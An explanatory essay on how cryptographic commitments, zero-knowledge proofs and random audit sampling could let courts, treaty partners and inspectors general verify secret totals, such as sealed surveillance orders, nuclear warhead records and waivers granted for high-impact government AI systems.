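*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) combines the three tools in a design for overseeing criminal surveillance. Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, federal judges order technology companies to hand over users' data. They often seal the order and forbid the company to tell the user. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had complained that courts forget to unseal orders and had proposed a public cover sheet for each one. The five MIT researchers replaced the cover sheet with a public log that nobody can edit.

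- The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when the seal expires.
- The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a proof that the request matches a judge's order.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that it supplied only what the order covered.

In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. With this log, no judge's commitment would have matched the forged orders, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. The company could have checked the log before it complied.

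The researchers' proofs are narrow. An agency can prove that it knows what is in its own commitment, or that the email address in its request matches the one in a particular order. Pointing to one order might reveal which judge signed it and when, so the agency can instead prove that the address appears in one of up to 1,000 recent orders. None of these proofs shows that the judge was right to sign the order.

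Judges also use the system to publish joint totals, such as the number of orders for data from Google. Each judge splits a figure into 12 pieces and sends one to each of 12 federal appeals courts, which compute the total. If all of the roughly 900 federal judges exchanged pieces with one another instead, the calculation would be slow and would stall if one judge went offline. The judges' figures stay secret as long as at least one of the 12 courts keeps its pieces to itself.

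| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Joint total with every judge taking part directly | Nearly 8 minutes for 300 judges |
| Joint total through 12 appeals courts | Under 20 seconds for 1,000 judges |
| Creating one proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking one proof | A few thousandths of a second to a third of a second |
| Size of one proof | 287 bytes |

These figures come from a simulation of all the courts on a single computer with made-up data, and the 20-second result counts only the time after the pieces had arrived. More complicated questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes. Even so, these times are trivial for a report that comes out once a year.

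The setup is a bigger concern, because anyone who keeps the random numbers used to create the system's keys can forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues propose having several trusted institutions create the keys together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its share. For secret AI, at least one of those institutions should be outside the executive branch.

### Warheads and exceptions

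The closest military design is a system for tracking nuclear warheads under a future treaty between the United States and Russia, described in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025). Whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, its owner sends the other country a commitment to the new record and a proof that the record follows the treaty's rules. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some commitments and asks the owner to open chosen fields, such as the location. Creating a proof takes about 37 minutes, mainly because neither country trusts the other's hash function and the system uses both. Checking a proof takes less than a thirtieth of a second.

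Perry and Zhukov also explain what happens when somebody breaks a rule for a good reason. If a blizzard delays a Russian train for 24 hours and a warhead's journey therefore exceeds the permitted time, Russia can't produce the usual proof. Instead, it has to mark the record as an exception, disclose the reason and prove that it has done so. The exception serves the same purpose as a waiver for an AI system.

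### Proving a total of AI waivers

A department could use the same method for its high-impact AI. Each use would have a record that lists the required safeguards, whether the system meets each one, and any waiver. On the day an official grants a waiver, the department would commit to the updated record. It would also prove that the record includes a waiver if it shows any safeguard missing. Because each commitment would be dated, no one could backdate a waiver after an accident.

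Posting a commitment for each waiver could itself reveal something, a risk Frankle and colleagues describe for judges in quiet districts. The department could instead post a fixed-size batch every month, padded with blank records.

At the end of the year, the department has to show that its total matches the commitments. Pedersen commitments make this easy. To commit to a number m, the department picks a random number r and publishes the remainder when g^m × h^r is divided by p, where g, h and p are fixed public numbers. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers. The table uses the toy values g = 4, h = 9 and p = 23, and records each use as 1 if it runs under a waiver and 0 if it doesn't.

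| AI use | Secret mark (m) | Secret random number (r) | Published commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Second | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Published at year's end | 2 | 10 | |

The department announces that there are two waivers and that the random numbers used in the commitments add up to 10. Any reader can multiply the commitments, 18 × 8 × 2 = 288, and divide by 23 to get a remainder of 12. The reader can then check that 4² × 9¹⁰ leaves the same remainder. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can find a false total that fits or work out which two uses have waivers. The department also needs a zero-knowledge proof that every mark is 0 or 1, because otherwise it could cancel out a waiver by marking another use −1.

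Foreign intelligence services could copy the log and keep it for decades, hoping to break it with better computers. No computer, however powerful, can extract a number hidden with Pedersen's method. A future computer might let a dishonest department open an old commitment to a different number, but that matters less for a waiver that expires within a year.

### Opening a random sample

The proof connects the total to the records, but it can't show that the records are true. An inspector general would have to open some of them and compare them with the actual systems. The inspector should choose them at random after the department has posted its commitments, when it is too late to change the records.

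Suppose 5 of 100 records are false and the inspector opens 20. The chance that all five false records are among the 80 left unopened is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

so the chance of finding at least one is about 68%.

| False records among 100 | Chance of finding one if 10 are opened | If 20 are opened | If 45 are opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 95% |
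| 13 | 77% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

If all 20 records turn out to be true, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 13 of the 100 are false. That is weak reassurance, but repeated samples strengthen it. If five records in every 100 were false each year, three yearly samples of 20 would have only about a 3% chance of finding none of them. In a larger inventory with the same rate of false records, the chance of finding one depends mainly on the number of records the inspector opens, not the share. With 50 false records among 1,000, a sample of 20 still has a 65% chance of finding at least one.

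Sampling is poor at finding a single false record, which may be the one that matters most. If a department has only a dozen waivers, the inspector should open them all and sample only the much larger number of uses that supposedly need no waiver. The defense secretary's power to stop some audits would apply here too, so the department should have to publish the number of records opened each year, even if it is zero.

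### Records that never enter the log

A cryptographic proof of a count can't detect waivers that nobody logged, systems that no office has labeled high-impact, or records that were false from the start. The Pentagon could have rigorously proved its count of zero waivers under M-24-10 while it was still compiling a list of its AI uses.

An inspector who samples the log and looks beyond the paperwork can find false records but not missing ones. In 2007, auditors of the FBI's national security letters found letters missing from the database because they opened case files. For AI, an inspector could start from contracts, software purchases or network traffic and check whether each system found there has a record. The office that counts waivers does not control these sources.

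Frankle and colleagues accept that no technology can force people to log what they do. Their design gives companies and agencies a reason to report each other, because a company that receives a request for data can see whether the agency logged it. If the two collude and post nothing, the design relies on a judge to notice when the data appears as evidence at trial. Classified AI rarely comes before a trial judge, so that safeguard would usually be missing.

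Perry and Zhukov argue that nuclear powers have strong reasons to keep accurate records, since a mislaid warhead could be stolen and foreign satellites could expose a false inventory. The argument is reasonable for warheads but much weaker for software, because an office that forgets to register a targeting model loses nothing and satellites cannot detect the model.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a partial solution for verifying North Korea's declarations of its nuclear sites. The scheme divides a map of the country into a grid of 151,200 points. North Korea would commit to a statement about every point, including the empty ones, and reveal the statements gradually as talks advanced. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show what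 it had declared there. If North Korea had falsely declared the point empty, the lie would be on record and an inspection could expose it.

Secret AI systems can't be listed by location on a map, but a department could make a cryptographic commitment to a statement about every software contract or every system with permission to run on its networks. An inspector who learned of an unlisted targeting tool could then demand the entry for its contract. If that entry left out the tool, a particular official would have made a false statement. This would not help with a tool that a unit built without a contract or permission.

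*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking declared AI work from finding undeclared work. Its options for finding undeclared work include whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence gathering. Whistleblower programs are simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. One of the many people who work with a secret system may be willing to tell an inspector that it was never logged.

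Some labels also depend on human judgment, such as whether an AI system is a "principal basis" for a decision, and a proof can only check rules written as calculations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores a similar problem in medicine, where an AI system drafts an assessment of an employee's fitness for work and a doctor has to review it against confidential records. For AI waivers, a proof could show that a named official had signed the label, but an inspector would still have to decide whether the official was right.

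### Proofs about the AI itself

If software logged its own use, the count would depend less on officials. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a system that attaches to each answer a proof that the stated model produced it, without revealing the model's inner workings. With such proofs, an inspector could check that a unit used the version of the model that had passed its tests. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that developers also make a cryptographic commitment to their training data and open it to a regulator. That could help an agency lawyer determine whether a contractor trained a model on data collected without a warrant.

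The computing power needed to create a proof is still a serious obstacle for large models. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the time and memory required depend heavily on the model's design and the length of the text. The paper favors secure hardware instead, which runs a model in a sealed part of a chip and issues a signed statement of what ran there. This takes less computing power, but the reader has to trust the chip.

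In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to monitor or control AI models in use. Ansari classed zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, and found no vendor that offered them. Ansari rated none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the situation in classified AI, where the state is also the party under review. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment of proofs that auditors request occasionally, where slow calculation matters less. A yearly check of waivers fits that description, and it needs proofs about short records, not about a model with billions of parameters.

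### Adoption

No government appears to have adopted such a system to check a secret total. In 2018 MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Frankle worked, reported that the researchers were exploring a prototype with federal judges, and Judge Smith hoped court administrators would embrace the idea. The courts are not known to have a working version.

The warhead system has come closest to official use. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that the State Department paid for a demonstration on December 13, 2022. The 25 people present included officials from the White House and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. They watched a proof of concept that used 50 invented warhead histories, and the project's technical leader acknowledged that it would track only declared warheads. The department also paid for a follow-up study, *Nuclear Verification's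 Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), but using the system for its intended purpose would require a treaty with Russia.

FDD's 2026 pilot modeled three energy companies and a fictional government office. FDD recommends that federal standards bodies write rules for these proofs before agencies accept them, which is sensible, because a badly written rule can lead to a valid proof of the wrong thing. *Don't Take My Word For It* (Hauser, Hanson and Dworaczyk, 2026), a magazine article from the consultancy Booz Allen, predicts that early federal pilots will deal with identity checks and access to computer systems.

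Departments don't have to wait for those standards to use commitments and random samples. In Perry and Zhukov's tests, an ordinary rented computer took about a sixth of a second to create a commitment, and inspectors general already know how to inspect files. A department could start sealing its waiver records with commitments now and add the zero-knowledge proofs later.
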